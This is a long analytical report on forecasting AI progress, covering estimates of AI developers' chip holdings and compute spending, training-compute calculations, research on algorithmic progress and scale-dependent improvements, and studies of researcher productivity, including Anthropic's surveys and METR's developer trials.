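To divide Nvidia's chips among these companies, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. It then takes analysts' estimates of each company's share and compares them with the company's capital spending. These estimates implied that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products than the year before. That seemed implausible because Meta was rushing to build AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for 2025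 to about 13%.

Owning chips and using them are different things. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has mainly rented from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parent companies' chips. But Google also rents chips to customers, and both parents use many to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for December 2025:

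| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
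| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its data centers |

OpenAI disclosed that its year-end power use rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. That gives about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the first. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the estimate from power.

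The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on a power figure of 1.4 GW from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the AI lab used between 33% and 80% of the company's working chips, a range it describes as "pretty rough".

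Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute operating worldwide, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%. This left room for their compute to grow faster than chip production. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the world total grew by only 2.6 times a year, they would reach 80% in little more than three years. Their growth would then have to slow toward the pace of chip production, unless production sped up. Growth in the leading developers' compute could therefore fall below its trend before 2030 even if chip sales continued on their own trend.

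### What the accounts reveal about spending

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

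Compute doesn't grow at the same rate as spending, because prices change. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year. But in 2026 demand pushed rental prices up by about 30%, as Epoch AI reported in May. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly well above the usual price. Some of the extra spending in 2026 therefore went to higher prices rather than more chips.

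Many of the figures for developers' spending come from press reports, but firmer ones are starting to come from stock-market filings. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI calculated from these accounts that compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training, made up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on R&D compute as on inference, and Z.ai about 20 times as much. Reports in The Information imply that Anthropic's spending was more evenly split in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to inference. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two that year, after using a larger share for R&D in 2024.

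Suppliers' filings can also show how much their customers are spending. CoreWeave had announced a $14.2 billion contract to provide Meta with compute through 2031. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 shows that two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch AI infers that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. Counting the whole contract as working compute from the day it was announced would have been far too early.

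### Estimating the training compute of one model

To connect a company's chips to what its models can do, forecasters need to know how much compute goes into a single model. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, a standard approximation for pre-training is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the network performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all used for every token, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

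The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × top speed × utilization

Utilization is a chip's actual speed as a fraction of its top speed. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which is about the size of the model in our example, on 16,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take about 66 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 25 million chip-hours, which would cost about $51 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. When a developer publishes enough for both methods, we can check one estimate against the other.

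Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts and achieve lower utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. When an analyst converts FLOP to cost, halving the assumed utilization doubles the estimated cost.

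Leading developers now often publish neither the size of a model nor the hardware they used, so analysts can only give wide ranges. Denain and Wu, for example, estimate that training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Epoch AI estimates that leading developers' training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But it has little data on models with private weights after early 2025, the period that matters most for extending the trend.

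### How much compute goes to final training runs

Even a good estimate of a company's R&D compute is a poor guide to the size of its next model, because the final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small part of the total. In March 2026 Denain and Wu compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in the twelve months to mid-2025, and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, models they never released and other research.

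The percentages are rough. Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. These problems seem too small to overturn the main result, especially since OpenAI spent about ten times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs.

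A company's total compute can be more than ten times what it uses for any one model's final training run. If OpenAI ran all the compute it had at the end of 2025 for a year at 40% utilization, it would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If half of that went to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D compute went to final training runs, all the models released that year would share about 10^27 FLOP. A forecaster who assigned the company's whole capacity to one model would overestimate its training compute by a factor of at least 20.

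The same numbers mean that a company could make its next training run several times larger without buying any chips, by cutting back on experiments. Training runs could then grow faster than the company's compute for a year or two, but the company would do less of the research that might have produced better algorithms. Training compute could also grow more slowly than the number of chips if experiments or inference became more valuable.

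The split also affects how quickly other companies can catch up. If most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from publications, rumors or the model's output could build a similar model for much less. Companies behind the leaders should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

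## Measuring progress in algorithms

Algorithmic progress is harder to observe than compute, because outsiders can't photograph a better training method or find it in a company's accounts. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret. Analysts therefore infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score.

In this comparison, anything that lowers the compute a model needs counts as algorithmic progress, including better training data. The comparison also requires models with equal performance and known training compute, and few such models exist. Some researchers therefore fit equations to all the published results they can find. Others train small models with old and new methods and compare them directly.

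### Estimates from published models

Many forecasters assume that algorithms improve about threefold a year. The figure comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, in this case Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

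loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a base year. The exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates a and b represent algorithmic progress, which each year makes a model of a given size perform as if it were larger and as if its dataset held more text.

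Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so savings on the two multiply. If better methods halved the parameters needed every 12 months and the data needed every 24 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. The study's estimate was also about 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

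The equation fits the data well, but it wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to the data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the study's real dataset sizes and dates. A true gain of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

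Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study's fit put it at about 0.04. If the study's β is too low, its fit understates the benefit of extra data and attributes gains from that data to the passage of time. Whitfill calculates that the study could have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain about 12%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

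The later study by Ho and colleagues, which put 179 models on a single capability scale, avoids part of this problem. It relates capability to training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so better methods would have produced about half of the gain even if compute had not grown.

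The result is very sensitive to k, because k is in an exponent. For Llama 2, k was 0.20, and for Llama 3.1 it was 0.12. Nobody knows why the two values differ so much. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the Llama 2 value implies a gain of 4.5 times a year and the Llama 3.1 value implies 12 times. Across the three generations, the estimates and their intervals range from 1 to 50 times a year.

As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. They divided the capability scale into narrow, overlapping ranges and measured how quickly the lowest training compute fell in each. In the ten ranges with enough models, the median gain was about 10 times a year, but individual gains ran from 2 to 400 times. Comparisons between just two models can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with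 roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, compares the published estimates. Their central values range from 3 to 20 times a year, and their intervals run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. With updated data, the interval for the 2024 study alone widens to between 1.5 and 64. Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Compounded over three years, that interval becomes 8 to 125,000 times.

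Ho's guess is higher than the 2024 study's figure partly because it includes post-training, which the study left out. Early models trained to reason at length before replying seem to have improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with 10 times more compute. There is too little public information about post-training compute to estimate a yearly rate for such gains.

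Comparing two OpenAI models makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A rate of 12% a year would have given less than a twofold gain over the five years.

If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, as the high estimates suggest, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' broadly similar designs. Ho offers two explanations: much of the gain came from better data, and some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow.

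### Better data and distillation

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. In 2019 developers trained on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter and rewrite their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data and training tasks.

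Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data separately from that of model design and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one raised scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the recipe raised them as much as using 3.7 times.

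Multiplying those gains gives a 44-fold improvement. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, the gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains can therefore greatly overestimate the total.

Even the combined rate is about half the rate the 2024 study found. Patel and Han give several possible reasons. They used only public recipes and datasets, they didn't test synthetic data, and coding or mathematics benchmarks would have given different numbers. Their largest runs also used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4 is estimated to have used, and some improvements may help only in large runs.

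Better data may matter less at that size. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot when researchers remove poor text. A large model can learn from much more text, and heavy filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper's finding that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. The 12-to-3.7 split is therefore good evidence about small models but weak evidence about the largest ones.

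Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also complicates the estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. An analyst who counted only the small model's compute would record a 33-fold gain in efficiency, although the small model couldn't have existed without the large one. Distillation saves compute for a company that is catching up, but it doesn't help a company train a model better than any that already exists, so a forecast of the most capable models should leave this saving out.

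Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of 6× a year. Including them lowered the estimate to 5×, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the fast rate. But this test depends on knowing which models developers distilled, and companies often don't say. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that OpenAI partly distilled its leading reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

### Replacing one component at a time

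In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. The 2024 study's trend implies a total gain of about 22,000 times over that period. The researchers took a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with just 3.6 million parameters. They swapped individual components for older or alternative ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

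| Component | What it does | Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | Keeps numbers in the network within a stable range | From after each layer's main calculation to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Decides how to adjust the weights after an error | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of words | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
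| Activation function | Transforms values inside each layer | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalization | Sets the formula for rescaling numbers | From LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of adjustments during training | Between three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from every change in the table except the optimizer gives 3.55 times, but together the changes gave only 1.33 times. Even going from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave a gain of only 7.9 times at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues also included generous estimates from other papers for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, but the total was still less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

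### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformers' advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a fairly weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. The researchers extended the two curves and estimate a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels. By contrast, the Transformer components introduced after 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size.

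A simpler example shows how this works. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. In the example, the design is worth 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily between those points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3:

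| Training run with the new design | Compute multiplier | Compute the old design would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.0 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

A researcher who tested the design only at 10^20 FLOP might dismiss it. But if a company adopted it at 10^22 FLOP and then scaled up to 10^25, the design's advantage over the old one would more than double without any new algorithmic ideas.

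The second scale-dependent improvement in the study was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas rather than from an experiment. The two rules give similar results at some smaller scales, but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

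At that scale they estimate these gains:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 times from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that they took from other papers

Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 might be about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

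The total is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP from runs many thousands of times smaller, assuming that the measured curves continued unchanged. Even if the curves are right at 10^16 FLOP, an error of up to 25% in the difference between their exponents could put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 times. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all these variations.

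It is harder to say whether today's improvements also depend on scale. Forethought argues that the study understates the effect because it treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. One later paper estimated a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute. The benefit of reinforcement learning may also grow with scale, because training can reward a model only when it succeeds at a task, and small models seldom do. But nobody has measured how that benefit changes with compute as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for Transformers.

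Some evidence also suggests that scale dependence is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI notes that models had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

### How the rate depends on the baseline and on compute

When the benefit of an algorithmic improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their efficiency is always twice as high, so the rate of progress is zero. Fast progress relative to a 2012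 baseline therefore doesn't imply that developers are still improving on their current methods at that speed.

Slower growth in compute would therefore slow measured algorithmic progress. In this example, all of the 63% comes from larger training runs. If compute grew only twofold a year, the same curves would give about 27%. Forecasters usually multiply a rate for compute by a separate rate for algorithms, so they would miss that a shortage of chips or power lowers both rates.

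Forethought estimated the effect of stopping compute growth, using an earlier version of the study that extended to 2025 and gave larger totals. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at that slower rate would have come from the one-time switch to Transformers.

A shortage of compute could also make improvements harder to find. Some methods that help large models look useless or even harmful in small tests. Other methods help small models but stop helping as models grow, which is common at OpenAI, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5. Researchers who can't run large tests will miss some good methods and waste time on bad ones.

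Past progress at fixed compute may be a poor guide to future progress. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements possible. If the set available at today's scale is unusually rich, researchers could make fast progress for a while even if compute stopped growing.

### Davidson's reply

These results matter most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms quickly while the number of chips hardly changes. Such forecasts often start from the past rate of algorithmic progress. If part of that rate came from larger training runs, these forecasts will overestimate the acceleration. Davidson accepts this but argues that the error is probably small, because AI companies are likely to compare their methods every few months with recent ones, not with methods from a decade ago.

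In Davidson's example, which again uses made-up numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model with 2025 methods, so it reports a gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. The company's usual calculation would overstate progress, but not by enough to change most conclusions.

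Short intervals help because each comparison starts from methods that already include earlier improvements. Once mixture of experts is part of the baseline, later growth in its benefit doesn't count as new progress. In the example from the table, a threefold increase in compute raises its multiplier by only about 13%, and the increase over a few months would be smaller. The 2024 study, by contrast, covers a period in which training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Davidson's argument therefore supports the rates that companies measure internally, but not the long-run rates that outsiders have estimated from published models.

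The argument also depends on a guess about how companies calculate their gains. Companies could settle the question by publishing two comparisons for each new model, one at its full training compute and one at the previous model's. If the two gains were similar, scale dependence would matter little over the time between the two models. If the gain at the previous model's compute were much smaller, forecasters would have to lower their estimates of what researchers could achieve without more chips.

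Even those figures would not show whether researchers limited to experiments at the 2025 scale would have found the 2026 methods. A company that is growing quickly may find those methods only because it can run larger experiments than it could in 2025. Retraining with them at the 2025 scale would show only how much they help at that scale.

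## Evidence from and about researchers

Forecasters follow AI researchers partly because researchers know the methods that companies leave out of their papers, and sometimes take that knowledge to new employers. The number of researchers also affects the rate of progress, and researchers see the results of experiments long before outsiders can test a finished model. Analysts can count researchers and trace their careers from public records, or ask them what is happening. The records are easier to check than researchers' answers, but analysts can learn little from them about how fast the research is going or how much AI is speeding it up.

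### Staff counts and job postings

Epoch AI collects staff counts from company statements and press reports. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counts of a whole company, its AI division, a single team or role, and contractors. One of the oldest figures is from OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which lists 52 employees.

The staff counts are hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's count for Google covers Google DeepMind, which leaves out many support staff elsewhere at Google, while its count for OpenAI includes support staff. Companies also outsource different work. xAI advertises jobs for people who label training data, whereas its competitors mostly hire outside firms for this or don't recruit for it publicly. A thousand employees at xAI may therefore include fewer researchers than a thousand at another company.

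A growing company may also be hiring more salespeople than researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. If a company with 2,000 employees, 600 of them researchers, hired another 2,000 in the same proportions as Anthropic's postings, its total staff would double but its research staff would grow by only 40%.

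Postings can also show which methods a company is pursuing. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds very realistic environments for training AI agents on long tasks, and OpenAI was hiring for one that works on self-play and simulators. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, while Anthropic had none. But a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and 20 openings may be for a large team or for one that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, so an analyst can at least see when a new kind of job first appeared and how long it stayed open.

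### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Author lists make it possible to trace researchers' careers. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised investors and competitors in January 2025. Their study for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covers the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston looked these people up in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, and found profiles for 211 and past affiliations for 201.

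Of those 201, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and all but four had at least one Chinese affiliation. Only 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for one year. Nine had stayed in the United States for five years or more, and three of those nine were still affiliated with an American institution. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers without American help, and that export controls on chips can't address this.

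In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that adds DeepSeek's two latest major papers:

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

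Of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70% ended up in China. The update reports that a longer stay in the United States didn't make people more likely to remain there, but only 13 authors had stayed for five years or more, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A core group of 31 people appears on all seven papers, so DeepSeek seems to have kept its most important researchers while it grew.

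Zegart and Johnston's other main claim, that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press accounts suggested, is weaker. DeepSeek's core group of most active researchers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on a document about OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares a core group with a full list, and the median for DeepSeek's full list was only 249. The rise to 681 a year later isn't conclusive either, because it partly reflects other researchers' citations of DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

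Some of the career histories also look wrong. The current affiliations listed for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the American branch of Otsuka, a drug company. OpenAlex may have merged people who share a name, a common problem with Chinese names written in Latin letters. Such errors would mostly add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the real share of authors trained entirely in China may be higher than 55%. They would also make the findings about people who returned from the United States less reliable.

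Neither version of the study tests whether researchers' backgrounds or moves predict what DeepSeek achieves next. No study of any company seems to show that a key researcher's move predicts the company's later results. Companies clearly believe that researchers matter, since they offer very high pay and impose strict noncompete agreements to keep them, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same article cites an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company.

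Anthropic now has one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster who had relied on where engineers were moving would look right. But Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year, and some engineers may have joined because they saw the company was already doing well. To separate these explanations, someone would have to record moves as they happen, use them to forecast each company's results, and check whether those forecasts beat ones based on compute alone.

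### What researchers say limits their work

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used its Claude models. They gave Claude work that was dull, self-contained or easy to check. They kept high-level design and decisions that depend on what several called taste. Some said that explaining a task to Claude took longer than doing it, because Claude lacked so much background about their team's code. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

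These answers suggest that as AI speeds up coding, judgment and checking take up more of the remaining time. Compute for experiments may also become a tighter limit, because an agent can easily set up many more experiments but the company still needs chips to run them. Anthropic's pre-training team used its coding agent mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

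An interviewer can also notice when someone has misunderstood the question. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI Futures Project used a written questionnaire to ask a handful of current and former researchers at leading companies how much AI was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. Their answers ranged from just over 1.05 to 2. From their other answers, the project concluded that at least two of them had confused the speed of their own work with the speed of overall progress. In a sample this small, two misunderstandings can change the result substantially.

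### Self-reported gains at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more of its staff's estimates than other companies have. The table gives them as multiples of what people think they would produce without AI:

| Period or model | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, as recalled a year later | 132 staff | 1.2× |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2×, mean 2.5×, range 1.3× to 8× |
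| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 staff | About 4× |

There was probably an increase, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the groups and questions changed, and the earliest figure relies on people's memory of the previous year. In the 2025 survey, about half the respondents had answered a general post on the company's internal channels, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Anthropic also warns that people may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers weren't anonymous.

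Anthropic's leaders gave much lower figures for the company as a whole. In February 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. In April the company wrote that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, although staff had just reported a fourfold gain. Both claims could be true. If a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments, coding four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

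People may also report how much faster they work when the forecaster wants to know how much more they achieve. Suppose a researcher with AI spends half a day on an analysis that used to take a full day, and the other half on a data dashboard that would have taken three days by hand. The researcher has done four days' work in one. But if the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the analysis, the researcher has produced only 1.2 times as much value as in a day without AI. This is a realistic worry at Anthropic, where staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as building dashboards, would not have been done otherwise.

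Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and ask managers rather than the people doing the work.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10× or more. METR could look at public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains in an earlier METR experiment.

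### METR's trials with software developers

In that experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time should reflect the effect of AI and not the choice of task.

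Developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and outside experts predicted 38–39%, according to a summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

We can use the size of that mistake to roughly discount other self-reports. Taking 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19% longer means working 0.84 times as fast, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 would erase the gain that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025, but would leave the April 2026 figure at about 2.7 times. The same discount may not apply to Anthropic's staff, because the developers in the trial knew their projects unusually well and used early-2025 models. Anthropic also says its staff avoid giving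 Claude the kinds of work that slowed down the trial's developers.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

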